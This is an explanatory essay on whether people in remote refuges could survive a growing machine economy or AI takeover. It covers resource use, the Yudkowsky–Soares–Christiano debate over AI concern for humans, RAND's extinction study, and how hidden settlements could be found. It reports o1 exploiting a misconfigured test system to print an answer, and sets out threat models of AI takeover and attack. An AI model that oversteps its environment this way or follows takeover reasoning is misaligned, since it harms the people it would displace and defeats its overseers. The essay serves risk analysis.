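The larger worry is that a machine economy could release thousands of times as much pollution and would have no health reason to stop. People banned PCBs and ozone-damaging gases largely because they threatened people. Chip factories also emit carbon tetrafluoride, a gas that traps thousands of times as much heat as the same weight of carbon dioxide and stays in the air for about 50,000 years. Machines that were not harmed by a warmer climate might have little reason to capture it.

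### Using up what people need

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, published in 2021 by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, describes how people could die out even if no machine set out to kill them. In the story, software manages companies better than people do, and companies that don't adopt it fall behind. Automated companies in mining, construction, property and utilities trade more and more with each other, until together they can run without human input. For years they sell people excellent goods at low prices, so regulators cannot easily show that they are doing harm. By the time people understand what is happening, they depend on these companies and cannot shut them down. The companies then gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

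A company that paid to keep a river clean would grow more slowly than competitors that didn't, so those competitors would eventually own most of the industry. Critch thinks other companies, or other machines, could take over any step in this process without changing the outcome.

One objection is that machines able to build whole industries could also provide people with food and clean air at very little cost, even if only a few rich companies still served human owners. But that cost may matter most early in the race, when a small disadvantage decides who grows. In any case, such help would do little for people in an unused niche, who by definition have no machines looking after them.

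Oxygen is the least convincing item on Critch's list. The atmosphere holds about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ tonnes of it, and burning fossil fuels uses roughly 38 billion tonnes a year, or one part in 32,000. At that rate, using up a third of the oxygen would take about 10,000 years. Air at sea level would then have about as much oxygen as the air in La Paz, Bolivia, at 3,600 metres, where people live normal lives.

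Growth would shorten this to about 240 years at 2.3% and 72 years at 10%, but the fuel would run out first. Nachtrieb and Smith list about 640,000 exajoules of coal, oil and gas, including deposits that may never be worth extracting. Burning all of it would use up about 4% of the oxygen, and the carbon dioxide would make the planet dangerously hot long before anyone had trouble breathing. If all the world's plants died and rotted along with the soil's organic matter, that would use less than 1%. Machines could remove oxygen deliberately, perhaps to prevent rust, but turning a third of it into iron oxide would take about 500,000 times as much iron as the world's yearly steel output.

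Fresh water could run short much sooner. Rivers carry about 40,000 cubic kilometres a year, and people withdraw about a tenth as much from rivers, lakes and wells. If machines got rid of their heat by evaporating river water, they could use the whole flow once they reached about 150 times present human energy use, or between seven and eight doublings. They could cool themselves with seawater or air, but would have no reason to where river water was easier to use. People in a wet refuge near the source of a river would be safer than people downstream of a mine, but they would still drink the same rain as everyone else.

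The earlier estimates for solar farms suggest that machines could use up farmland sooner than Critch's other two examples. Farmland is also the least important of the three to foragers, who do not farm.

### Would machines keep the Earth cool for themselves?

The British scientist James Lovelock, known for the Gaia hypothesis that living things help keep the Earth fit for life, was hopeful about people sharing the planet with machines. In *Novacene* (2019), he wrote that he expected electronic beings to replace people as the most intelligent life on Earth, and thought they would need to keep the planet cool too. The Sun is slowly getting brighter, and Lovelock believed that above about 50°C a planet with oceans would become destructive to both electronic and organic life. Because plants and other organisms help cool the Earth, he concluded that machines would want to preserve them and would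 have no reason to fight people.

Bardi suggests that trade would give machines a different reason to stabilise the climate. He thinks they may find that living cells make some organic compounds better than factories in space can, and that biological brains compute with less energy.

Both arguments may be right about what machines would want, but that might not protect people. The Earth's average temperature is now about 15°C, so Lovelock's limit would allow about 35 degrees of warming. Almost everything that would ruin a human refuge could happen before the temperature reached that limit. Bardi's argument gives machines a reason to preserve useful cells, but they could grow those in tanks. Drug companies have made human insulin this way since the 1980s, using bacteria and yeast that don't need a forest around them.

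Machines would have only a weak reason to keep the air cool. Solar panels lose 0.3% to 0.4% of their output for each degree they warm, so ten degrees would reduce their output by 3% to 4%. Power stations that run on heat would lose a similar share. These losses are tiny compared with the 950-fold growth in energy use that would cause the warming. Computers also tolerate more heat than people do. ASHRAE, an American engineering society, recommends air of 18 to 27°C for servers but has a category for equipment that can run at 45°C. Humidity is the main problem for people, because sweat stops cooling them when it can't evaporate. In tests in humid air, young volunteers' body temperature began to climb steadily when a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth read about 31°C.

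Machines might also want a colder planet than people do, since cold air and water make computers easier to cool. The last ice age averaged only about six degrees colder than the centuries before industry, yet ice covered most of Canada and Scandinavia. Cooling the Earth by blocking sunlight would also reduce plant growth. Machines' preferences may also change, and the philosopher Forrest Landry expects selection to favour machines that remake the environment to suit their own needs.

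Even if every machine preferred the present climate, they might still fail to keep it. A company that builds another fusion plant gets all of the power but shares the harm from the warming with every other company. People have known for decades that they would be better off with a stable climate, and they have still warmed the planet by more than a degree. Machines under one central control could avoid this problem, but competing machines of the kind Critch describes would need enforceable agreements. People in remote places would need those agreements too, so their refuge would be more like a reserve the machines had granted them than a place the machines did not use.

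### Sealed habitats

People could try to avoid bad air and heat by living in a sealed building that recycled its own air, water and food. The best-known test is Biosphere 2, a glass complex in the Arizona desert that cost about $200 million and covered 1.3 hectares. It contained a farm, a small rainforest, a marsh, a desert and a coral reef. Eight people lived inside from September 1991 to September 1993.

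By the sixteenth month, oxygen had fallen from 20.9% of the air to about 14.5%. At the building's altitude, this was like being at about 4,000 metres, and the crew became tired and irritable. Microbes in the rich soil were using up oxygen and giving off carbon dioxide. Plants would normally have turned much of that gas back into oxygen, but the building's concrete had absorbed a lot of it. Managers outside pumped in oxygen so that the crew could finish the two years. The crew grew most of their food but lost a lot of weight. All the pollinating insects and most of the vertebrates died, while ants and cockroaches thrived.

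In his blog post *Biosphere Theatrics*, Murphy argues that such projects cannot work because species need thousands of years of living together to form a stable ecosystem. The oxygen problem seems easier to fix than he suggests. From 2017 to 2018, volunteers in Beijing took turns living in Lunar Palace 1, a smaller sealed habitat where plants supplied their oxygen for 370 days. Its designers did not try to reproduce several wild ecosystems at once. A year is still far short of the centuries a refuge would have to last.

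Energy is harder to do without. An outside plant supplied Biosphere 2 with electricity and with hot and cold water to control the temperature. Average desert sunlight on its 1.3 hectares delivers about 2.6 million watts, over 3,000 times the crew's body heat. Much of it came in through the glass, and without cooling the building would have overheated within hours on a summer day. The crew couldn't block the light, because their crops needed it. If machines had made the outside air hotter, the cooling equipment would have had to work harder.

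At Biosphere 2's price of $25 million per person, housing the 1,500 to 3,000 people in the earlier genetic estimate would cost $37 billion to $75 billion. More importantly, they would need pumps, seals, glass and electronics for as long as the outside remained unlivable. If the cooling failed, they might have only hours or days to repair it, whereas a village can go years without spare parts. They would therefore need either their own industry, including mines and a power supply, or regular deliveries from the machines.

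## Whether machines would leave land and sunlight they could use

If a growing machine economy could use almost any place, people would need machines to grant them a reserve of land and sunlight that the machines could have used themselves. How much machines would give up by doing this depends on when they granted the reserve. If machines bought land instead of seizing it, people would also have to be able to afford to stay.

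### Earth's share of the Sun's light

The Sun shines equally in all directions, so Earth catches the same share of sunlight as the share it covers of a sphere drawn around the Sun. Earth's radius R is 6.37 × 10⁶ metres and its distance d from the Sun is 1.496 × 10¹¹ metres. It blocks a disc of area πR², and the sphere has an area of 4πd², so the share is

πR² / 4πd² = (R/2d)² = (2.13 × 10⁻⁵)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

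Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. Machines might one day surround the Sun with solar collectors, an arrangement called a *Dyson swarm*. Leaving a gap for Earth would then reduce the energy they collect by at least that share.

Keeping people alive would take somewhat more than leaving a gap for sunlight, because the collectors would also give off waste heat. Collectors closer to the Sun than Earth would turn nearly all the light they caught into heat. If they radiated it evenly in all directions, Earth would receive about as much of this heat as it now receives in sunlight. With sunlight still coming through the gap, Earth would absorb more than twice as much energy as it does today, which is far more than enough to set off a runaway greenhouse. The machines would therefore also have to point their radiators away from Earth.

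### Why a small cost might still be too much

In 2024, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compared the fraction of the Sun's light that reaches Earth, 4.54 × 10⁻¹⁰, to the same fraction of a billionaire's wealth. The French luxury-goods billionaire Bernard Arnault had about $170 billion, so his equivalent was $77.18. Arnault could easily afford to give a stranger that much, but he won't. Yudkowsky thinks machines with no concern for people would likewise not leave Earth its sunlight, because collecting it would give them slightly more energy for whatever they wanted.

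This comparison refutes the claim that the size of the Solar System would keep Earth safe. Because the Solar System is so large, machines would give up little by sparing Earth, but they would still need some reason to do it. The comparison doesn't show that they would lack one, which Yudkowsky argues separately. Arnault does give money to things he cares about. After the fire at Notre-Dame in 2019, his family and company pledged 200 million euros, more than a thousandth of $170 billion. So a lot depends on whether machines would care about humanity as Arnault cared about the cathedral, or only as much as he would care about a stranger asking for $77.

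Yudkowsky also assumes that at least some machines would keep seeking more energy. A machine that would settle for a few gigawatts would have no reason to collect the rest. He replies that developers would not stop at such machines, because if an AI escaped into the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, its developer would call it a failure and build another.

He cites a security test of OpenAI's model o1 as evidence that training produces persistent AI systems. The program that o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start. The model found a badly configured part of the test system and used it to start a new copy of the program, with a command that printed the answer. This shows that o1 persisted at a task, but it is weak evidence that an AI would want unlimited energy, because a system can work very hard at a goal and stop once it has reached it.

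### What indifferent machines would gain from the biosphere

In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Nate Soares, MIRI's president, gives several reasons why indifferent machines would destroy living things. He points out that machines could use forests as well as asteroids, as long as the forests yielded more energy than harvesting them took.

His first reason is that living matter is fuel. He says that burning a square metre of biosphere releases about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area, though he was recalling the figure from memory and warned that he hadn't checked it for years. It is roughly right for land. The world's plants contain about 450 billion tonnes of carbon, and burning them would release about 1.7 × 10²² joules, or about as much energy as the land receives in seven days of sunlight at 200 W/m².

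How much this fuel would matter depends on the size of the machine economy:

| Energy source | Time to deliver as much energy as burning all plants |
| --- | --- |
| Present human energy use | 27 years |
| All the sunlight reaching Earth | 28 hours |
| The whole output of the Sun | Less than a ten-thousandth of a second |

A young machine economy could therefore gain a lot of energy from burning forests, although it would have to cut, move and dry the wood. Burning them would add almost nothing once machines had surrounded the Sun with solar collectors.

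Soares replies that even a small amount of early energy could be valuable. The universe is expanding, so distant galaxies are moving permanently out of reach, and machines that set out sooner could reach more of them. Yudkowsky makes the same point in *Transcript*, a 2023 question-and-answer session with the podcast Bankless. He says an AI could leave Earth and ignore people if it wanted to, but it could start colonising the universe slightly earlier by first using up the energy on Earth's surface.

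The second reason is that machines could kill the biosphere without touching it. Soares expects the biosphere to freeze once machines enclose the Sun or take it apart. If they only enclosed the Sun, their waste heat might keep Earth warm, but plants can't use waste heat to grow, so they would die anyway.

Third, people who had built one superintelligence might build another that could rival the first. Soares thinks killing people would be easier than building everything to withstand such a rival. One reader replied that the machines could post several AI guards for every person using a tiny share of their resources. People in a wilderness without electricity or chip factories would have little chance of building a rival.

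### Whether machines might care slightly

The best-known reply to Soares comes from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop the training method behind ChatGPT. In a comment on the same essay, he guesses that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by only a billionth to a trillionth. Even a tiny preference for keeping people alive would outweigh that gain. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting the environment. He thinks they would also spend more than that on treating fictional characters well or respecting gods they doubt exist.

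Christiano defends the idea further in the comments on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, another essay by Soares. He says people care at least a little about what powerless creatures want, and he sees no good reason to be confident that AIs would care much less. He still thinks an AI takeover has about a 50% chance of killing billions of people, and that a takeover would probably be a mistake even if it killed nobody.

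Yudkowsky and Soares answer that making an AI care slightly is about as hard as making it care completely. In the Bankless session, Yudkowsky compares it to writing a system that behaves like Windows 11 only a tiny fraction of the time, which would still require writing all of Windows 11. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they add that there are many ways to care about people and that most would turn out badly. An AI that wanted people to get what they wished for might grant every wish until somebody wished for everyone's death. An AI might also store people's minds in a computer to save space, or count nematodes as people and build a paradise for them. Or it might alter people to suit its own taste, as a human conservationist might remove painful parasites from nature.

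Christiano finds this unconvincing. He thinks most people who found that a creature hated their help would try something else, so he doubts that the right sort of concern is so rare. Other readers doubted his evidence from human kindness. One liked chickens and would have spent a large part of their money to end factory farming, but would not have minded a future without chickens. Another asked why an AI with a trillionth part of kindness might not also have a trillionth part of cruelty. Christiano agreed that an AI might want to do something terrible to people. He was arguing only that it was unlikely to have no preference about them at all.

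The Windows comparison is less persuasive because developers do not have to build concern for people from nothing. Yudkowsky grants that an AI trained on a huge amount of human writing probably understands some things about people, though he says there is no obvious way to make it act on their values. Preserving a wilderness refuge also requires less understanding than creating a good future for humanity. Machines could do it by staying out and keeping the air and climate livable, without knowing what the people inside would ideally want. Leaving people alone is still a specific preference, and nobody has shown how to give it to a superintelligence reliably. But this preference avoids most of the bad outcomes on Yudkowsky and Soares's list, which come from machines trying to help or improve people.

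### What slight concern would pay for

Even if a machine cares slightly about people, whether it spares Earth depends on how it weighs them against everything else it wants. Let W be its total resources, c the share it must give up to spare Earth, and k the value it puts on people surviving.

If each doubling of its resources is worth the same amount to the machine, it values them at ln W, the natural logarithm of W. Giving up the share c then costs it −ln(1 − c), which is almost exactly c when c is small. It spares Earth if

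k > c

With the whole Sun at its disposal, c is 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, so an extremely small k is enough. If every unit of resources is worth as much to the machine as the last, it spares Earth only if

k > cW

Here the required concern for people, k, grows with the machine's resources, W. As W grows, the same share of resources provides more of the other things the machine wants, so a fixed k may no longer be enough.

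A reader of the Redwood Research notes made this objection using the example of a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents. The shopper won't spend 1% of their money on apples, but will just buy peaches. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the notes, replied that by slight concern he meant a willingness to spend a small share of one's resources, however large those resources were. He said that even fairly utilitarian people would probably not kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy. He agreed that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter would have no reason to spare people. Nobody knows which kind of preference an AI would get from training.

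Machines that cared slightly about people might not preserve the places where people live either. Greenblatt thinks they could still boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere while keeping people alive in shelters. They might also scan people's brains and run copies on computers. He estimates that preserving Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the machines' eventual resources. Keeping people only as copies would take perhaps a trillionth, so the least demanding way to keep humanity in existence might leave no wilderness.

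### Why the early years are the dangerous ones

These tiny fractions apply only after machines have spread through space. While they are confined to Earth, its land and sunlight are nearly all they have. The table shows the share of available sunlight that machines would give up by sparing the whole planet.

| Sunlight available to machines in space | Share they give up to spare Earth |
| --- | --- |
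| None | All of it |
| As much as reaches Earth | One half |
| 100 times as much | About 1% |
| A million times as much | About one millionth |
| Nearly all of the Sun's output | About one part in 2.2 billion |

A smaller reserve, such as a tenth of Earth's land, would take about a tenth of the sunlight used by machines that operated only on land. That is still a far larger share than in the last row, and machines with only a slight preference for people might refuse to give it up. The later stages could follow quickly. If machines doubled their collectors in space every year, they would go from the second row to the third in less than seven years and to the last in about 31. People might need protection for only a few decades before machines could spare Earth with little loss, but protecting people would take a larger share of the machines' sunlight during those decades than at any later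 time.

Keeping people alive would also delay the machines' industrial expansion, though Greenblatt estimates that the delay would probably be less than a month. That would be a trivial loss for a machine economy with no rivals. The philosopher Toby Ord has estimated that the expansion of the universe puts about one part in five billion of the reachable galaxies out of reach each year, so a month's delay would put about one part in 60 billion out of reach.

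A machine economy that paused for the same month would lose far more if it had a rival. If two machine economies each doubled every year, the one that paused for a month would be 1 − 2^(−1/12), or about 5.6%, smaller than the other when it resumed. That is more than three billion times the loss for a machine economy without rivals. If they doubled every month, the one that paused would be half the size of its rival. It might then lose a war or the best sites, and so lose any chance to spare people later.

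This is why Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AI systems is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. He also thinks rapid industrial growth is more likely to kill people by ruining the climate than by blocking the Sun. Soares doubts that AIs would fight over resources for long, because he thinks one AI could quickly gain a decisive lead. That would remove the pressure of competition, but people would depend entirely on what the winner wanted. So slight concern for people could be enough to keep them alive under one dominant system, but could fail to protect them among several competing systems, even if each would have preferred people to live.

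### Estimates of how many people would die

In autumn 2025, Greenblatt estimated a 25% chance of human extinction after a takeover. He gave an 85% chance that the AIs have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and a 20% chance that such a motive isn't enough, because the AIs might be impatient, locked in a race, or never get round to acting on it. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.80 gives about a 70% chance that a slight motive exists and is enough. After allowing for AIs that care a lot or don't want to expand quickly, he estimated a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

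If expansion hasn't already caused extinction, he also expects the takeover itself to kill about 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of killing everyone. He adds perhaps another 4% chance of extinction from AIs that actively want to kill people. Together these guesses give the overall figure of about 25%.

In a later reply to readers, Greenblatt raised his estimate of the chance that expansion kills more than half of humanity, or does something equally bad to them, to about 35%. He thought there was about a 35% chance that AIs would care enough on their own to devote more than one ten-billionth of their resources to keeping people alive. He gave a 75% chance that trade would give them an incentive to do so, provided that they cared about *acausal trade* and nobody offered more for a different outcome. Acausal trade is cooperation between parties who can't communicate but can predict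 what each other would do. For example, beings in another part of the universe might reward AIs that spared their creators. The AIs might also meet aliens and trade with them directly.

Much of his optimism therefore depends on beings nobody has observed. Someone who gives no weight to such trades is left with the 35% chance that AIs care by themselves, minus the cases where competition or impatience overrides that concern. Such estimates also change easily. In the discussion of Soares's essay, one participant lowered their estimate of the chance that a misaligned takeover would kill more than 99% of people from 50% to perhaps 20%.

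### What trade guarantees

The scenarios so far assume that machines either take land or leave it alone. If machines respected property rights, they would have to buy or rent land, and people could try to earn enough to keep some. Optimists often appeal to *comparative advantage*, a principle the British economist David Ricardo explained in 1817. It means that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything.

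For example, suppose a machine workshop can make 100 tools or grow 50 sacks of grain in a day, while a person can make one tool or grow two sacks. The person is worse at both. But the workshop gives up two tools for each sack it grows, while the person gives up only half a tool. If they trade one sack for one tool, both gain. The person can grow two sacks, sell one and finish the day with a sack and a tool. Without the trade, the person would have had a sack and half a tool.

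This makes the person better off than without trade, but it doesn't ensure they earn enough to live on. A person who needed three sacks a day would starve with or without the workshop. The example also assumes that the person keeps the land the grain grows on. Yudkowsky points out that taking the land may be more profitable than trading with the people on it, as it was for Europeans in the Americas. Even if people kept their land, machines would buy from them only if nobody else sold the same thing for less. Arnault wouldn't pay $77 for a biscuit he could buy elsewhere for a dollar, even if it were worth $77 to him.

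### How machines could outbid people for land

Even without theft, people could lose land because they couldn't afford the rent. A tenant can pay at most the value of what the land produces, minus all other costs. Suppose a machine company and a wheat farmer both want the same sunny hectare (10,000 square metres). Solar panels there would produce an average of 40 W/m², or about 3.5 million kilowatt-hours (kWh) a year. The prices below are invented.

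| | Machine company | Wheat farmer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly output | 3.5 million kWh | 5 tonnes |
| Price | $0.02 per kWh | $250 per tonne |
| Value of output | $70,000 | $1,250 |
| Other costs | $35,000 | $0 |
| Highest possible rent | $35,000 | $1,250 |

The machine company can pay 28 times as much as the farmer, even though the table assumes that the farmer works for nothing and has free seed. On a cloudy hectare with half the sunlight, the company's output would be worth $35,000, just enough to cover its other costs. It would pay no rent, so the farmer could stay. But if those other costs halved, the company could pay $17,500 and outbid the farmer there too.

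Wheat would have to cost $7,000 a tonne before the farmer could match the first bid. Someone who lived entirely on wheat would then need nearly $1,600 a year for food, compared with about $56 at the original price. Machines might supply cheaper food, for example by using electricity to feed edible microbes. If a tenth of the electricity ended up as food energy, feeding a person whose body uses 100 W would take one kilowatt, which would cost about $175 a year at two cents per kWh.

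But wages could fall too. If a robot could do a labourer's job for five cents an hour, nobody would pay the labourer more, and 2,000 hours of work would earn $100 a year. The labourer would still gain from trade but couldn't afford even the electrically produced food. High rents would ruin people who depended on wages but enrich landowners. Someone who owned the sunny hectare could rent it out for up to $35,000 a year and live comfortably without working.

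### What happened to horses

Horses faced a similar problem when motor vehicles became cheap. They could still pull carts and ploughs, but their work was no longer worth the cost of feeding them. *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, on Yudkowsky and Soares's website, says that horse numbers fell by more than 80% from their peak around 1910. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1920 and about 3 million by 1960. At the peak, farmers used roughly a quarter of American cropland to grow feed for these animals, and they could use most of it for something else once tractors replaced the horses and mules.

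Horses didn't die out, and the United States now has more than 6 million, mostly because people enjoy riding and keeping them. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that people would likewise survive only if they remained useful to AIs or if AIs cared about them in particular. If the human population fell by 80%, as the horse population did, about 1.6 billion people would be left. That would be plenty to preserve the species, but most people now alive would have died or left no descendants.

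The comparison with horses leaves out some important differences. Much of the fall in horse numbers came from owners breeding fewer foals rather than from horses dying early. Horses also owned nothing, whereas some people own land or shares that could support them if machines replaced their labor. But many people own little besides their ability to work.

### Living on property

The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz studied this problem in a 2017 paper on AI, income distribution and unemployment. If machines can replace workers but the supply of another resource, such as land, is fixed, cheaper machines can lower wages and enrich the owners of that resource. A government could tax the owners' gains to compensate the workers. More speculatively, Korinek and Stiglitz consider very intelligent machines that multiply and compete with people for scarce resources. These machines could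 bid up prices until people were too poor to survive, which is close to what Moravec predicted for people who had to compete with robot companies. Redistribution could prevent this only while someone could tax the machines or their owners.

The economist Robin Hanson describes a more hopeful arrangement in *The Age of Em* (2016). His machines are *ems*, computer copies of particular human brains. They crowd into a few hot cities, where they can work closely together, and they copy themselves until wages fall to roughly what it costs to run an em. People can't survive on such wages, so they retire and live elsewhere on income from land, shares and other investments.

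Hanson thinks an em economy might double every month or so. If investments grew as fast, $1,000 would become more than $4 million in a year, so even people with small savings could become rich. He expects ems to leave this wealth alone mainly because they would rely on the same laws and financial markets to protect their own property. But he warns that people with no property, insurance or charity to fall back on might starve. The poorer half of the world's adults own only about 2% of its wealth, so billions of people could be at risk.

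People could gradually lose their land even while getting richer. Suppose that all investments return 25% a year, machines reinvest everything, and people spend a fifth of their returns, so their wealth grows by 20% a year. After 50 years, people would be about 9,000 times richer, but the machines would be about 70,000 times richer. If land prices had risen as fast as the machines' wealth, people could buy only 13% as much land as they could at the start. To avoid losing land this way, they would have to own it from the start and never sell it. Unless the law exempted land that people lived on, a tax on its market value could force them to sell, even if the tax was meant to support people without property.

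Hanson's retirees would thus live on land that the machines let them keep. Ems might understand them better than other machines would, since ems are copies of human minds. Machines not based on human minds might find other ways to protect one another's property without recognising human owners.

Even if machines respected property, many people already living in the wilderness could lose their land. Indigenous peoples manage or hold rights to about a quarter of the world's land, but in many places the law treats the state as its owner. In those places, the government could legally sell the land to a machine company, and the hunters and herders living there might receive none of the money.

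## Whether remote people could survive an attack or stay hidden

A machine company that wanted a herder's pasture could evict the herder without killing anyone. People living in places that machines have no use for would not even have to fear eviction. Machines would need some other reason to attack them.

### Why machines might attack people who compete for nothing

The usual suggestion is that survivors could become dangerous later, by building a rival AI (Soares's worry) or sabotaging the machine economy. Both dangers shrink as people lose technology. AISafety.info accepts in *Wouldn’t AI takeover leave survivors?* that an AI might not bother to target remote populations as long as they didn't start rebuilding civilisation.

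People in a refuge without chip factories could not build a rival AI. Their descendants might eventually, but people took roughly 10,000 years to get from the first farms to the first computers. Written records might shorten that to centuries, though the population would also have to grow into the millions.

Sabotage takes much less. In 2013, somebody with a rifle disabled 17 transformers at an electricity substation near San Jose, California, and the repairs cost more than $15 million. But that substation was beside a highway, and reindeer herders a thousand kilometres from the nearest power line could not reach one. Even if they did, a machine economy with millions of substations would lose little. The risk is higher for a refuge that tries to stay modern, because the books, workshops and radio links that would help it recover from disasters would also make it look more dangerous.

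Machines that considered only their own costs would gain by attacking if

pL > C

Here p is the chance that the survivors would do serious damage, L is the size of that damage, and C is the cost of finding and killing them. p falls as people lose technology, but L rises as the machine economy grows. Suppose that an attack would cost a millionth of a year's output, and that a rival AI would destroy half a year's output. Attacking would then be worthwhile if the chance of such a rival were greater than one in 500,000, so people who were very unlikely to do damage might still be attacked.

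However, watching remote people would take machines less effort than killing them. Rebuilding an industry takes decades and requires mines, roads and furnaces that are easy to see from the air. Machines that could reliably spot these would gain very little by killing people before they started to build.

Remote people could also become targets in a war between others. During the Malayan Emergency, which began in 1948, communist guerrillas in the forest got food and information from the Orang Asli, the indigenous peoples who lived there. Although the Orang Asli were no threat by themselves, the British authorities moved thousands of them into guarded camps, where hundreds died. If machine economies were fighting each other, one might likewise attack people who could be useful to its enemy.

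### Whether an attack could kill everyone

Killing nearly everyone is much easier than killing everyone. AISafety.info quotes a participant in a forecasting tournament that defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 survivors. The participant thought perhaps the most common argument there against extinction by AI was that it would be hard to get below that number.

In a report published in May 2025, Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of the American research organisation RAND examined whether an AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, disease or climate change, but not whether it would try. They hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, plentiful and dispersed. Vermeer summarised the report in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

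They concluded that nuclear weapons would probably not be enough to kill everyone. Even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads, it could not hit everyone, contaminate all the farmland, or produce as much ash as the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs.

Vermeer's team considered disease a plausible extinction threat. A disease that killed 99.99% of the world's 8 billion people would still leave 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. But the team judged that an engineered attack could probably kill closer to 100%. The main obstacle to extinction would be communities that cut themselves off once they realised what was happening.

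The value of remoteness also depends on where the 800,000 survivors would be. If one person in 10,000 survived everywhere, remoteness would be almost no advantage. A city of a million would have 100 survivors, but a village of 500 would have only a 5% chance of having any. Remoteness would be a great advantage if the disease instead killed everyone it reached but missed some islands and forests, because whole communities would survive there with their families and skills intact.

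The team thought ordinary climate change would not cause extinction either, because people could move as far as the poles. But releasing a few hundred million tonnes of the most powerful industrial greenhouse gases, less than the weight of plastic people make each year, could leave "no environmental niche left for humanity", so hiding would not protect people.

Vermeer says none of these scenarios could happen by accident. That may be true of an AI inside today's economy, but a machine economy that kept growing on Earth could overheat the planet by accident.

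The team concluded that an AI would fail to cause extinction unless it had all of the following:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems it needed, such as weapons or chemical factories
- the ability to persuade people to help it and hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep going without people after society collapsed.

In a machine-dominated world, most of this list is already in place and machines have little need to persuade anyone, so only the objective might be missing. The RAND study is therefore much better evidence about a sudden attack in the present world than about people who have to live beside machines for centuries.

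The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch group concerned with dangers from AI, made a similar objection. It pointed out that conquerors rarely need to kill everyone to take control. The German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the Dutch population, and the Netherlands surrendered. Machines that took control this way could cause extinction later, by any method and over any length of time. The group also saw no reason a superintelligence would limit itself to the threats RAND chose.

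If an attack missed 800,000 people, machines could spend a thousand years looking for them, which is a good answer to the claim that machines couldn't kill everyone. But unlimited time doesn't give machines a motive, and machines in full control would have less to fear from survivors than machines still fighting for control. The German occupation of the Netherlands supports both points. After the Dutch surrender, who died depended mainly on whom the Germans wanted to kill. Most Dutch people survived the occupation, but the Germans murdered about three quarters of the country's Jews.

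### While machines still need people

Yudkowsky has suggested that losing a conflict with a powerful AI could be as deadly as everyone on Earth dying within the same second. AI Impacts, an AI research group, replies that an AI that killed everyone at once in a world like ours would probably doom itself too. Power stations need staff and spare parts. The processors that run AI systems last about five to seven years, and only a few companies can perform each step in making new ones. Much of what their engineers know is not written down, and other companies have found it hard to copy.

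An AI could learn to do all of this itself, but it could only be sure it had succeeded by trying. People would notice an AI practising chip manufacture or running its own power grid much more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals. AI Impacts accepts that an AI might instead persuade or force the right engineers to work for it, but thinks this would be difficult because there are so many of them, spread across so many countries. The argument also depends on the AI caring about its own future. An AI without long-term goals might not mind destroying itself, though it would also have less reason to seize control.

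One reader objected that the argument overstates the AI's problems by leaving out how the AI might solve them. For example, an AI that could run on a tenth of the world's processors might store the rest as spares and keep running for decades while it learned to make more.

Machines that depend on human workers have a reason to spare them, but only until machines can run the whole supply chain, from the mine to the finished chip. In a machine economy, by definition, they already can. Even before that point, machines that depended on engineers in Taiwan would have no such reason to spare hunters in the Amazon.

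People could be in the most danger soon after machines could maintain themselves, when machines would no longer need people but people would still have armies and chip factories. Before then, machines would lose too much by killing the people they depended on. Centuries later, people in the wilderness would probably be too weak to be worth attacking. During the most dangerous years, cities and military bases would be more urgent targets than a hunting camp, but a disease or a nuclear winter could still reach the camp.

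### What gives a settlement away

In 1978, a helicopter pilot looking for somewhere to land a team of geologists saw a garden on a mountainside in southern Siberia. It belonged to the Lykovs, a religious family who had fled into the forest in 1936 and lived there for more than 40 years without the authorities finding them. Their huts were hard to see among the trees, but their potatoes needed sunlight, so they had to grow them in the open, where they could be seen from the air.

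Most settlements would be easier to find now. The table lists what existing equipment can do.

| Sign of people | What satellites and aircraft can detect | What makes detection harder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clearings and gardens | Satellites photograph nearly all land every day, with about 3 to 4 metres to a pixel | Persistent cloud, or small plots under trees |
| Huts and paths | The sharpest commercial satellite images have about 30 centimetres to a pixel | Leaves |
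| Fires | Satellites find burning fields but usually miss cooking fires, which heat cameras on aircraft can find | Thick forest or a cave |
| Body heat | Heat cameras on low-flying aircraft can find a person in the open | Leaves, or ground as warm as skin |
| Boats | Radar satellites find most large steel ships, even at night or through cloud | Small wooden hulls and rough water |
| Radio | Satellites can locate many transmitters to within a few kilometres | Short, weak signals, or silence |

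People in hiding could easily give up radio, but they would still need fire and food. A family might cook only at night and scatter its crops among the trees, though it would harvest less. Hiding would be much harder for a population large enough to last. At a density of 10 people per 100 square kilometres, 1,500 foragers would occupy 15,000 square kilometres and live in perhaps 50 bands of 30. Even if each band had an independent 99% chance of staying hidden, the chance that all 50 did would be only about 60%. Once machines found one band, paths between camps or a captured hunter could lead them to others.

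### How long a search would take

Turchin and Green, in *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, suggest that a hostile AI might decide that hunting down small groups in remote places would take too many resources if those groups posed no immediate risk to it. They add that its assessment of the risk might change over time.

Searching for remote people might require fairly few resources. An aircraft that flew at 50 km/h and examined a strip 200 metres wide would cover 10 square kilometres an hour, or 100 in a ten-hour day. A fleet of 10,000 would cover a million square kilometres a day. It would cover all of the world's land, about 149 million square kilometres, in about 150 days, and the 47 million square kilometres of wilderness in about 47 days.

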